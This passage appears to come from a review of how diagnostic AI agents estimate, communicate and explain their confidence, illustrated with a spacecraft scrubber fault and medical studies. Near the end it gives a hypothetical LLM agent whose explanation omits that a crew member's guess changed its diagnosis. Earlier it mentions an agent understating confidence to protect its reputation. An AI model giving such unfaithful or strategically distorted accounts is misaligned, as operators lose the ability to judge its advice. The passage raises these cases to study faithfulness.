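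A second way is to ask the model the same question many times and measure how far its answers agree. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) repeated each of 94 multiple-choice cases 20 times. They converted the spread of answers into a score from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement). They also tried a hybrid score, which multiplies the share of runs that gave a particular answer by the model's average stated confidence in that answer. The table compares their calibration errors with those reported by Boie and colleagues.

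| Model | Text questions, stated confidence | Ultrasound, stated confidence (first answer) | Ultrasound, agreement | Ultrasound, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.060 | 0.340 | 0.266 | 0.192 |
| GPT-5 | 0.063 | 0.176 | 0.140 | 0.098 |
| GPT-4o | 0.127 | 0.468 | 0.377 | 0.356 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.094 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 0.208 | 0.119 | 0.122 |

The model that was best calibrated on text questions had a calibration error of 34 points on ultrasound cases, where its first answers were right only 49% of the time. The prompts differed, and calibration error is unstable with only 94 cases, but the gap is too large to ignore. Good calibration on one task is little reason to expect it on another, so a spacecraft designer can't rely on a calibration figure from a medical benchmark.

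Agreement was better calibrated than stated confidence in all four models that Han and colleagues tested, but it didn't always discriminate better. With Gemini 3 Pro, the first stated confidence had an AUC of 0.53, barely above chance, against 0.78 for agreement. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, stated confidence was slightly better, at 0.71 against 0.67. The hybrid had the highest AUC in three of the four models, but Han and colleagues devised it on the same 94 cases, so it needs testing on others. It also multiplies two numbers that are at most 1, which lowers an overconfident model's confidence, and that alone may explain some of the hybrid's better calibration.

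Repeated sampling is slow. GPT-5 took about 71 seconds to answer a case once and more than 29 minutes to answer it 20 times. Ten runs were about enough to give stable results, but they took nearly 16 minutes, and the commander in the cabin has only a few minutes. Running the samples in parallel would shorten the wait if the spacecraft had the computing power.

Counting answers is easy when the options are A to E. In free text, "the bed is saturated" and "the adsorbent is full" are the same diagnosis in different words. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping answers that share a meaning, which another language model can judge, and then measuring the spread over the groups:

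SE = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. (The fuller version weights answers by the probabilities the model gave them.) Suppose an agent answers ten times in ten different wordings, six of which mean a saturated bed and four a drifting sensor. Treated as ten distinct answers, they have an entropy of 3.32 bits, the highest possible. Grouped by meaning, they have 0.97 bits. If nine of the ten meant a saturated bed, the figure would be 0.47. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) describes how to convert entropy into a confidence score that starts at 1 and shrinks as entropy grows. The conversion keeps the cases in the right order, but a score of 0.7 on that scale does not mean that the agent is right 70% of the time.

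*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) uses the method to detect answers that are wrong and arbitrary, as when a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes another. It does not claim to catch a model that is consistently wrong, which is a serious gap in diagnosis. In *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a patient who reports only a fever. Flu, a cold and pneumonia are all possible, but a model trained on a great deal of data about flu may answer "flu" every time. Its answers then agree because of its training data, even though the patient's illness is still uncertain.

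Some methods estimate confidence from the probability the model assigns to each piece of a word as it writes. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025), these probabilities had lower overall error scores than stated confidence for every model tested on US medical exam questions, although for GPT-4o the difference was only 0.09 against 0.10. In longer answers, averaging the probabilities can hide doubt about the first piece. Ren and colleagues show a wrong diagnosis of "anticholinergic toxicity" that the model split into five pieces. It gave the opening "Ant" a very low probability but the pieces that followed very high ones, so the average was still a confident 0.754.

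Ren and colleagues compared 27 methods on Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1, revealing each patient's information in six steps from 1% to 100%. Stated confidence followed accuracy most steadily as information came in. For GPT-4.1, its correlations with accuracy were 0.98 or higher on all three datasets, while those for semantic entropy, a sampling method they could run only on Llama-3.1, ranged from 0.51 to 0.90. These correlations don't show that stated confidence is better than sampling overall, because a model that was 30 points too sure at every step would still correlate perfectly. On questions from medical licensing exams, agreement methods were the best at separating right diagnoses from wrong ones.

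So the medical results don't establish which method of estimating confidence is best. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), which tested small models on questions about medical images, found that sampling gave better-calibrated confidence than asking the model to state it, and that no prompting strategy consistently helped. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (2026), 88.4% of the worst errors came with high stated confidence, including all of Grok's, 93.8% of GPT-4o mini's and 61.5% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Newer models have replaced most of those in these studies and may do better, but a designer has to measure that on the agent's own task.

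Ren and colleagues take a more promising approach, checking whether the agent has enough information as well as whether its answer looks right. Their method, MedConf, retrieves a description of the diagnosed disease, lists the symptoms it should produce, and notes whether the patient's account supports, contradicts or omits each one. The model then bases its confidence on that list. A diagnosis of appendicitis from stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever gets a confidence of only 30 out of 100, because decisive symptoms are missing. MedConf outperformed the other 27 methods in its developers' own tests. An operator could also use the list of missing symptoms to decide what to check next.

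### Words, numbers and silence

An agent with good probabilities still has to communicate them. Words are quick to read but vague. One crew member may take "probably" to mean 55% and another 90%. If the threshold for replacing a bed is an 11% chance that it is saturated, even an "unlikely" saturated bed could be worth replacing. Tomsett and colleagues note that people tend to use "sure" and "confident" when they lack knowledge, and "chance" and "probability" when the world itself is unpredictable, so the choice of word may suggest the wrong kind of uncertainty. Still, Boie and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people over-relied less on an LLM's answers when it expressed uncertainty.

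Numbers are more exact, and they seem to help a little. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), people who saw an AI's prediction were much more accurate than people who worked alone. Also showing them the AI's uncertainty added a small gain in accuracy that only just reached statistical significance, and it brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. The tasks included credit and census data, and neither involved diagnosis.

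In interviews for *EUCA* (2021), a project on explanations for lay users, almost everyone understood an accuracy rate, but many struggled with a margin of error. An estimate such as "The scrubber will recover in 20 minutes, plus or minus 8" may therefore need a picture or a plain range. Many designers turn probabilities into frequencies, such as "46 of 100 cases like this one", because people find them easier to reason about. But a frequency also suggests that somebody counted cases, so if the 46% came from multiplying estimates, as in the cabin, the agent should not imply that it has 100 recorded cases.

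A ranked list of possible causes with their probabilities suits the cabin better than a single answer, provided the display also marks the causes worth acting on. "Sensor drift 51%, saturated bed 46%, fan 3%" may still lead the commander to start with the most probable cause. With "Replace the bed unless its probability is below 11%; it is now 46%", she can see what to do and object to the consequences assumed in the 11% threshold. A prediction set would show that two causes remain open, which is useful if she has time for another test, but not how close their probabilities are.

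The agent can also abstain, or withhold a diagnosis, when its confidence is too low. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports that semantic entropy raised accuracy on general questions by letting models answer selectively. The benefit depends heavily on discrimination, which is how well the agent's confidence separates right diagnoses from wrong ones. If the agent with a calibration error of 0.10 withheld every diagnosis below 80%, accuracy on the diagnoses it still gave would rise from 65% to 70%, but it would withhold 60 right diagnoses to avoid 40 wrong ones. An agent that abstains should still show its differential, because the crew have to respond to the alarm.

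### Telling people where the agent does well

Developers often publish one accuracy figure for the whole system. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested whether that helps. They asked 272 people to make 40 judgments each about whether a person described in a short profile earned more than $80,000. One group worked alone, and four had help from a model that was right 80% of the time. The first of these four saw only the model's predictions. The second also saw its overall accuracy, the third its confidence in each prediction, and the fourth how often it had been right about similar people.

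To find similar people, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict when the model would be wrong. Each end point of the tree grouped people with similar profiles, and the display showed the model's accuracy for that group, for example 82.5%. When the model was wrong, the confidence or similar-cases accuracy shown was rightly low about half the time and misleadingly high the other half.

| What participants saw | Average score | Odds of following wrong advice with a low figure | Odds of following wrong advice with a high figure |
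|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 (baseline) | 1 (baseline) |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% | 0.61 | 2.79 |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 0.55 | 1.88 |

Showing people the model's overall accuracy made them follow it more but did not clearly improve their scores. Showing its confidence or its accuracy on similar cases did improve scores, by about two right answers out of 40 compared with working alone. Both of these groups averaged slightly above the model's own 80%, but neither reported a better understanding of the model.

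Worryingly, the last column shows that when the model was wrong and the figure was high, people followed it more often than if they had seen no figure. People shown the model's accuracy on similar cases were misled slightly less than people shown its confidence, but the difference was not statistically significant, and those shown confidence had a slightly higher average score. These results fit poorly with the later account in *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), which applies them to physicians and presents similar-case accuracy as what helped, and as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original participants were also lay people guessing incomes, who learned after every answer whether they were right.

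The study still gives designers good reason to replace an overall accuracy figure with something specific to the case. Similar cases will be few on a spacecraft, so the agent should show the count, such as "right in 7 of 9 earlier faults like this", rather than "78%", which hides how few cases there were.

### After the agent has been confidently wrong

A misleading confidence figure can also damage later diagnoses. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, had people bet up to 10 cents on whether a simulated AI had answered a question correctly. The questions had fictional premises, so players had little to judge by except the AI's stated confidence. One group saw 60 answers with reasonable confidence. Another saw ten such answers, then five wrong answers given with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more with reasonable confidence.

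The five errors cut the average bet from 7 cents to 5, and the share of correct judgements from 89% to 78%. Players also earned less on every later question, about 4.0 cents compared with 5.2. When a further experiment varied the number of errors, a single confident error had no clear effect on bets, but three did. After five errors, players had largely regained their ability to tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones by the last 20 questions, but their bets stayed low.

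Right answers given with low confidence reduced players' bets less, but they reduced earnings by nearly as much, at 4.2 cents a question. An agent that habitually understates its confidence to protect its reputation therefore causes its team to waste right answers.

These players learned at once whether the AI was right, and a mistaken bet lost no more than a correct one won. A spacecraft crew may find out late or never that the agent was wrong, so they may trust the agent too much for longer. If they do find out, they may also lose trust in its diagnoses of other kinds of fault. When Dhuliawala and colleagues made the AI confidently wrong only about maths, or only about trivia, bets fell on the other subject too, by roughly half as much. If an agent is confidently wrong about the scrubber a few times, the crew may be slower to believe it about the power supply, even if it diagnoses power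 faults well.

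## Choosing and producing the explanation

The commander needs an explanation to understand why the agent favours one cause over another and how she could check whether it is right. Even a well-calibrated probability doesn't provide this information. Designers have many methods for producing explanations, but these answer different questions, and an accurate answer to a question she didn't ask can mislead her.

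In the cabin, the agent used a high carbon dioxide reading and normal airflow to estimate a 51% probability of sensor drift, 46% of a saturated scrubber bed and 3% of a failed fan. The commander might want to know why the agent diagnosed drift, why it favored drift over a saturated bed, what would change the ranking, whether the crew has seen a fault like this before, or how the agent reached its diagnosis.

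### Why this diagnosis?

Feature attribution scores each input by how much it contributed to the model's answer. Most explanations of single predictions take this form. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, complain that developers usually start from a mathematical notion of importance and ask only later, if at all, whether people find the scores useful.

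LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, needs no access to the model's insides.

1. It makes many altered copies of the case, for instance by changing readings, deleting words or covering patches of an image.
2. It runs the model on each copy.
3. It gives more weight to copies that resemble the real case.
4. It fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the weighted results.

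LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g). Here f is the diagnosing model, π(z) measures how similar copy z is to the real case, and Ω(g) penalises complexity. The operator sees the weights in g as a bar chart or highlighted words.

LIME's fit holds only near the case being explained, and the designer must decide what counts as near. Because LIME draws its altered copies of the case at random, two runs on the same case can rank the inputs differently. Some copies also describe cabins that could not exist, such as one with a dead fan motor and normal airflow, and the model's response to an impossible cabin is poor evidence about the real one.

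SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, uses a rule from game theory for sharing winnings among players who contributed unequally. The players are the inputs, and the winnings are the change in the model's output between having no inputs and having all of them. The share of input i is its Shapley value:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

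The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the model's output given only the inputs in S. The formula averages how much adding i changes the output, over every possible order of adding the inputs.

Two inputs can be added in only two orders. The probability of a saturated bed is 30% with neither input, 36.0% with only the high reading, 36.5% with only the airflow, and 45.8% with both. The high reading adds 6.0 percentage points if it comes first and 9.3 if it comes second, an average of 7.6. Airflow adds 6.5 or 9.8, an average of 8.1. The same calculation for drift, which starts at 50%, gives +11 points for airflow and −10 for the high reading.

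These scores are all correct, but they could easily mislead the commander. Airflow has the highest score for both the saturated bed and the drifting sensor because normal airflow nearly rules out the fan, which raises the probability of each. That makes airflow look like the most important evidence about both, but it is normal equally often with either fault, so it can't help her choose between them.

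Attribution is better at exposing a bad input. If a crew member knows that the airflow meter has been sticking, she can see that 11 of drift's points depend on it. She will need a short list of inputs, though, and SHAP takes more computation as the list grows. Twenty inputs can form more than a million sets, so the software usually works from a sample of them. It also has to fill in the inputs left out of each set, often with values from other cases, which can again produce cabin conditions that couldn't occur.

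For images, the attribution is usually a heat map. Grad-CAM, a common method, works on neural networks whose layers map where particular visual patterns occur. It takes the last such layer and computes ReLU(Σ αₖAₖ). Here Aₖ is one of the layer's maps, αₖ is the average rate at which the diagnosis's score rises as that map's values rise, and ReLU replaces negative totals with zero. The physician sees warm colours over the areas that raised the score.

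A heat map shows where the model found its evidence but not what it found there. A red patch on a chest X-ray might mean the model responded to fluid, a tumour or a tube that another doctor had inserted. *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions* (Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which such maps helped people learn which image features a system was sensitive to, but didn't improve their predictions of its answers to new images.

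### Why this and not that?

People who ask why usually have an alternative in mind. After surveying philosophy and social science on how people explain things, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues conclude that an explanation should contrast the answer with an alternative, cover every alternative, come in simple parts, use quantities that people understand, and leave out whatever matters little. They build such explanations from weight of evidence, an old statistical measure that I. J. Good popularised. For a sign e and two causes h and h′:

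weight of evidence = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | h′) ]

A positive weight favours h and a negative one favours h′. Bayes' rule then becomes an addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + weight of evidence

Without logarithms, the agent starts with the prior odds of a saturated bed against drift, which are 0.30 / 0.50, or 0.6. It multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5, for the high reading and by 0.9 / 0.9, or 1, for normal airflow. The resulting odds are 0.9, slightly in favour of drift. In natural logarithms, the same calculation is −0.51 + 0.41 + 0, or about −0.1.

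The evidence favours the bed, and drift ranks first only because it is the more common fault. The commander could not have learned this from the attribution, and it may well change her mind. If the crew fitted a new sensor last week, she has reason to doubt that half of all faults are drifting sensors. The prior odds of the bed against drift would only have to rise from 0.6 to just above 0.67 for the bed to become the more likely fault.

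When the bed is compared with the fan, the prior odds are 1.5. The high reading multiplies them by 1 and the airflow multiplies them by 9, for final odds of 13.5. All the evidence in this comparison comes from the airflow, which didn't help at all in choosing between the bed and drift. A single list of scores can't show how much the airflow matters in both comparisons.

Keeping the prior separate also guards against the common mistake of ignoring how rare a cause is. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give the example of a fever that doubles the odds of flu. The odds double whether flu is common or rare that month, so the physician still has to consider how common it is. Ten machine-learning practitioners tried a tool based on the method. Most could answer questions with it, but even in this group some struggled with prior probabilities. A display for a crew should probably avoid the term "prior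 probability" and describe drift as "the more common fault".

An agent with a hundred thousand possible diseases can't compare every pair. The proposed solution is to rule out groups in stages, for instance bacterial diseases first and then all but one of the viral ones. But the choice of groups changes the explanation. Suppose the agent first compares drift with "the air really is bad", which covers both the bed and the fan. The prior odds are even, and the high reading multiplies the odds of bad air by 1.5. But normal airflow now multiplies them by 0.64, because it makes one of the two sources very unlikely. A crew member who had just read that airflow doesn't matter would think the agent was contradicting itself. Grouping causes by the repair they need would avoid some of this confusion.

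The full formula accounts for overlapping signs by weighing each sign given the ones before it, so a second sensor that shares the first one's electronics gets a factor close to 1 and doesn't count twice. But most of the credit goes to whichever of the overlapping signs comes first. The method also requires figures for how often each cause produces each sign. A neural network that goes straight from readings to a diagnosis doesn't contain those figures, so the designer has to estimate them separately, and any errors in the estimates carry over into the explanation.

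### What would change it?

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different answer, and the operator reads it as a sentence beginning with "if". In the form that Wachter and colleagues introduced, the software searches for an altered case x′ that minimises λ[f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′), where f(x′) is the software's output for the altered case, y′ is the different answer, and d is the distance between the altered case and the real one, x. The weight λ sets how much reaching y′ matters relative to staying close to the real case.

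The nearest counterfactual is often useless because the operator already knows it. For example, the commander knows that there would have been no alarm if the reading had been below 3 mmHg. A counterfactual about a reading that nobody has taken yet, such as one from the portable sensor, would help her more.

Suppose the portable sensor has its own electronics and, when held beside the fixed one, reads high 95% of the time if the bed is saturated or the fan has failed, but only 5% of the time if the fixed sensor has drifted. A high reading would multiply the odds of a saturated bed against sensor drift by 19, from 0.9 to 17.1, and raise the probability of a saturated bed to 88%. A normal reading would raise the probability of drift to 95%. The agent can explain the same finding in three ways.

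| Form | What the commander reads |
|---|---|
| Attribution | Sensor drift, 51%. Normal airflow, +11 points. High reading, −10 points. |
| Contrast | Drift rather than a saturated bed, because drift is the more common fault. The high reading favours the bed by 1.5 to 1. Airflow does not separate them. |
| Counterfactual | If a portable sensor beside the fixed one reads high, a saturated bed is 88% likely. If it reads normal, drift is 95% likely. |

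The crew can learn what to check next only from the counterfactual. The contrast comes closer than the attribution because it shows that they need a sign that distinguishes the bed from drift, but they would have to think of that sign themselves.

The check is useful because it could change what they do. The 46% probability that the bed is saturated is well above the 11% threshold for replacement. A normal reading on the portable sensor would cut that probability to under 5%, and they could leave the bed alone. With the same losses as before (1 unit for replacing the bed, 9 for leaving a saturated one) and counting both possible readings, the expected loss is 0.70 if they check first and 1 if they replace the bed without checking. The check is therefore worth making if the check itself adds a loss of less than 0.30 units. An agent could run this calculation for every available check and recommend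 the one that reduces the expected loss the most.

Counterfactuals become dangerous when people mistake a change in the model's input for a change in the world. Andringa, Baptista and Santos (2025), in *Counterfactual explanations for remaining useful life estimation within a Bayesian framework*, apply them to a neural network that estimates how many cycles of use an aircraft engine has left. One kind of counterfactual shows which changes in the sensor data would raise or lower the estimate. They suggest that mechanics could use it to plan repairs, for instance by lowering a temperature that reduces the estimate. But raising the estimate doesn't necessarily extend the engine's life, since a faulty thermometer that read too low might raise it just as well.

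A doctor's counterfactuals are usually about the patient. *Explaining Explaining*, by Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues, gives the example of a patient who would not be so tired if she had kept taking her iron supplement. That claim depends on knowing what iron does in the body. An agent needs similar causal knowledge before it can recommend an action based on a counterfactual, and a model that has only learned which readings occur together lacks that knowledge.

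The other kind of counterfactual in the engine study shows which changes in the data would make the estimate more certain, which is closer to what a diagnostic crew needs. When Andringa and colleagues used these counterfactuals as extra training data, the model's typical error fell from 9.56 cycles to 8.47. This result shows that the model became more accurate, but not whether mechanics who read the explanations make better decisions.

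### What is it like?

Physicians and engineers often reason from earlier cases, and an agent can help by retrieving similar ones. It represents each case as a list of numbers, measures the distance between the present case and every stored one, and shows the nearest few. If the agent uses a neural network, the designer can take these numbers from inside the network, so that the nearest cases are those most similar in the features the network uses. A crew diagnosing an alarm might see three earlier alarms with their readings, confirmed causes and successful repairs.

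The usual method picks examples that share the agent's answer, so an agent that wrongly diagnoses drift can still find three real cases of drift that look much like the current one.

Cau and colleagues tested the effect on 659 people who identified a handwritten digit and 665 who judged whether a review was good, average or bad. Each person made one decision after seeing a neural network's answer, which was wrong in half of the cases the researchers chose. One group saw no explanation. A second saw three similar cases, an explanation style called "inductive" because the reader has to infer a general rule. A third saw a Grad-CAM heat map or words highlighted by LIME, the "abductive" style. The fourth saw stated reasons, the "deductive" style, either as a sentence about the digit or as a list of words with their weights for and against each verdict. The researchers also sorted the cases by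 the network's level of uncertainty. The table gives the odds that people agreed with the network's answer, compared with people who saw no explanation.

| Task and state of the network | Similar cases | Heat map or highlights | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, network sure | 3.8 | 0.29 | No clear difference |
| Digits, network unsure | 3.7 | 5.3 | No clear difference |
| Reviews, network sure | No clear difference | 0.41 | No clear difference |
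| Reviews, network unsure | 2.8 | 5.1 | 2.7 |

In the digit task, similar cases made people agree with the network more often, whether its confidence was high or low. When the network was wrong with high confidence, similar cases cut the odds of a correct answer to about an eighth of the odds without an explanation. Cau and colleagues conclude that inductive explanations led to over-reliance in both tasks. The evidence from the review task is weaker, because similar cases raised agreement only when the network's confidence was low, and no explanation style clearly changed how often people were right.

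Heat maps and highlights made people less likely to agree with a network when its confidence was high and more likely to agree when its confidence was low. The researchers have no explanation for this. With these explanations, people recognised only about 22% of the low-confidence cases as low-confidence. An agent should therefore state its uncertainty explicitly instead of relying on the operator to infer it from a heat map.

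These results deserve caution because the digit experiment used only 24 images, divided among the explanation styles. The finding about similar cases when the network was sure but wrong comes from two images, and something odd about those two could account for much of it. The participants could also read a digit or a restaurant review without help, whereas a crew may have no independent way to recognise a saturated bed.

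A designer can reduce the risk with little extra work by also showing the nearest case that had a different cause. If the closest match to the present alarm was caused by a drifting sensor and the next closest by a saturated bed, the crew can look for what distinguishes the two. If no stored case is close, the display should leave the space empty.

### How did the agent reach it?

An agent that reasons with rules can print the ones it used, as MYCIN did for physicians. Nirenburg and colleagues updated this idea with "under-the-hood panels". In their demonstration, a simulated drone and ground vehicle search an apartment for a man's lost keys. The panels show how each robot interpreted his request, what is on its agenda, and its reasoning in plain English, such as the need to find out where he last saw the keys before starting the search. They argue that only agents built on explicit knowledge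 can explain themselves properly, and that language models suit the parts that need no explanation. They report no user tests, so we don't know whether the panels help anyone catch a mistake.

The panels don't show what the robots do by machine learning, so in diagnosis they could omit the step where an error occurred. Suppose a neural network misreads the raw telemetry and passes "airflow normal" to a set of rules. The crew can follow every rule from there to "sensor drift" and find nothing wrong, because the trace begins after the network's mistake.

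Agents that have to act before they are certain often plan with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It consists of the possible states of the world (S), the agent's actions (A), the chance that an action leads from one state to another (P), the observations the agent can receive (Ω), the chance of each observation in each state (O), and the rewards (R). The agent can't see the state directly, so it keeps a belief b, which is a probability for every state. After taking action a and observing o, it updates the belief:

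b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum runs over the earlier states s. If the state doesn't change between observations, this is the same multiplication that produced the cabin's percentages. The agent then looks ahead and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) uses sentence templates that the agent fills in from these parts. In the cabin, the belief could become "A saturated bed is 46% likely" and the observations "The fixed sensor reads high; airflow is normal." The observation probabilities could become "A drifting sensor reads high 60% of the time", and the rewards "Replacing the bed will use the last spare." These are the numbers the agent plans with, but the sentences don't show the operator how it combined them to reach a decision. If the 60% is wrong, the explanation will repeat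 the error.

The same researchers tested the templates in online missions. A robot scouted a building and declared it safe or dangerous, and its human teammate decided whether to spend time putting on protective gear before going in. A teammate who went into a dangerous building unprotected was fatally injured, and the team had to start again. In *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), 202 people completed three missions each. Some worked with a robot that was always right, and others with one whose faulty camera sometimes missed gunmen, which led it to call a dangerous building safe. The table shows the results for the faulty robot.

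| What the robot added to its verdict | Missions completed | Correct decisions | Trust in its ability (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52% | 72% | 4.31 |
| Chemical sensor and camera readings | 43% | 74% | 4.28 |
| Those readings plus the microphone's | 94% | 87% | 6.07 |
| Its confidence, as a percentage | 97% | 92% | 6.15 |

Explanations that gave readings from two sensors were no better than no explanation. People might work out that the camera was unreliable, but when it detected no gunmen they still didn't know whether to put on the gear. The microphone gave them a second source, since it could pick up a suspicious conversation in a building where the camera detected nobody. The portable sensor in the cabin would also provide a second source. When the robot was always right, explanations made no significant difference to trust, understanding or performance.

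This is some of the best evidence that an explanation can help people reject wrong advice, although the versions weren't tested under the same conditions. The researchers added the microphone and confidence versions in a second round of recruitment, after the two-sensor version had failed, and shortened the robot's messages at the same time. The differences in completed missions are probably too large to be due to these changes alone.

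Hearing how confident a robot was helped people decide, but it didn't show them what was wrong with the robot. In *Is It My Looks?*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues (2018) gave 61 students at an American military school eight missions, each with a robot that assessed 12 out of 15 buildings correctly. The robot stated its confidence in half of the missions.

| | No explanation | Confidence stated |
|---|---|---|
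| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |
| Decisions that followed the robot | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Trust in its ability (1 to 7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Felt understanding of its decisions (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Score for naming the faulty parts (0 to 1) | 0.414 | 0.275 |

Trust rose while people followed the robot less, so a questionnaire alone would have given the wrong idea of what they did. As a rough reconstruction, if each decision was either right or wrong, the averages imply that students who saw no confidence figure followed about 86% of the robot's right advice and practically all of its wrong advice. Students who saw the figure followed about 90% of the right advice and 35% of the wrong. A designer should want this pattern, in which people reject much more of the wrong advice and still follow most of the right advice.

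In the last two rows, students who saw the confidence figure felt that they understood the robot better, but they were worse at naming the parts that needed repair. They could decide when to ignore the robot without knowing what was wrong with it. That may be enough for a commander choosing whether to act in the next minute, but the crew member who has to repair the faulty sensor also needs the observations.

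Language models add a new kind of explanation because they can write out their reasoning in full. In *Explainability of Large Language Models*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) review several ways to explain a single output, including attribution scores, explanations in ordinary language, step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought), and documents the model retrieves to support its answer. They caution that it remains unclear whether the output is faithful to the written reasoning.

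Steps that an LLM writes before its diagnosis can influence the diagnosis, unlike reasons it writes afterwards when the commander asks for them. An LLM will also readily give a contrast or a counterfactual when asked, without calculating it. "A high reading on the portable sensor would point to the bed" may be a good guess, but the 88% should come from a program that does the multiplication.

A log of an AI agent's tool calls is often more useful to operators than its written explanation. An LLM agent gets its data by calling other programs, and the software around it can record the time, request and result of each call. If the explanation mentions normal airflow, operators can look for the entry where the agent read the airflow meter. If there isn't one, they have found an unsupported claim without judging the agent's reasoning. The log can't show whether the agent used what it read, and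 a long log is tedious to search in an emergency.

Similarly, a citation to the paragraph on saturated beds in the scrubber manual lets a specialist check the agent's claim if she opens it. The paragraph may exist but not support the claim, or it may describe an older scrubber. If nobody has time to open the citation, it mostly just makes the text look more reliable.

### Matching the method to the decision

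Designers have little firm guidance on which explanation method to choose. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the field had no standard measure or experimental protocol for comparing methods, so researchers relied on intuition or improvised tests. Comparisons with clinicians have also given mixed results.

Some explanation methods will take too long to be worth considering. Nayyar (2020) points out that a robot that explains itself during an evacuation might slow people down, and that emergency workers learn to avoid conversation for this reason. In the experiments by Cau and colleagues, people spent about 103 seconds on a digit without an explanation and about 210 with one, though an additional survey question may account for some of the difference.

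The table is a starting point for a designer who has already listed the operators' decisions. Its times are rough judgements, which the designer should replace with measurements from simulated faults.

| Method | Decision it suits | Time to use it | What the operator has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution scores | Whether the diagnosis depends on an input she distrusts | Under a minute, if the list is short | What each input measures, and that the scores don't compare causes |
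| Image heat map | Whether the model responded to a relevant part of the image | Seconds | How to read the image herself |
| Contrast with weights of evidence | Which of two repairs to start | A minute or two | The difference between a common cause and one that fits the signs |
| Counterfactual about a new reading | What to check next | Seconds, plus the check | How to carry out the check |
| Similar past cases | Whether an earlier repair is worth trying again | Several minutes | Enough about the equipment or disease to notice what differs |
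| Confidence and sensor readings from a planning agent | Whether to follow this piece of advice | Seconds | What each sensor can miss |
| Rule trace | Which step of the reasoning to correct | Minutes to hours | The rules and the system they describe |
| LLM's written reasons, with tool record and citations | Whether a particular claim has support | A minute per claim | Where to find the original reading or document |

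## Checking that the explanation matches how the agent reached its diagnosis

Suppose a crew member types to an LLM agent, "High carbon dioxide again. Probably that sensor." The agent replies that the sensor has drifted, because drift is the most common fault in this part of the cabin and airflow is normal. Both reasons are true, and a specialist on Earth would find them convincing. But drift and a saturated bed are almost equally likely, so her guess was enough to change the diagnosis. Without it, the agent would have diagnosed the bed. The explanation doesn't mention her influence, so she thinks the agent independently confirmed her suspicion.

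This explanation is plausible but not faithful to how the agent reached its diagnosis. "Drift, mainly because you suggested it" would sound much weaker, but it would help the operator more because she would know to discount the diagnosis.

Judging how sensible an explanation looks doesn't show whether it is faithful, meaning that it matches how the agent reached its diagnosis. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) lists fidelity, its term for faithfulness, separately from clinical plausibility. Expert approval measures only plausibility. To measure faithfulness, testers have to change something and run the agent again.

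### Testing scores and heat maps

The most direct test removes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest.

1. Record the probability the agent gives its diagnosis.
2. Replace the top-ranked input with a neutral value, such as its average.
3. Run the agent again and record how far the probability falls.
4. Continue down the ranking, then repeat the test with inputs removed in random order for comparison.

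In the cabin, removing the airflow reading cuts the probability of drift from 51% to 40%, which matches airflow's SHAP score of 11 points. Drift still ranks first, so a tester who recorded only the leading diagnosis would see no effect.

da Silva (2026), in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, ran a deletion test on three neural networks that look for breast cancer in small images of lymph node tissue. The software blanked out the highest-ranked pixels in 100 steps and averaged the fall in the probability of cancer, so a larger figure means a more faithful map. For comparison, da Silva measured how well each map matched the area that pathologists had marked, dividing the area they shared by the total area that either covered. Grad-CAM++ is a refinement of Grad-CAM that draws sharper boundaries.

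| Method | Average fall in probability | Match with pathologists (best network) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.61 | 0.46 | 14.2 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| LIME, average of three versions | 0.53 | 0.49 | 31.7 |
| LIME on a square grid | 0.49 | 0.44 | 8.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

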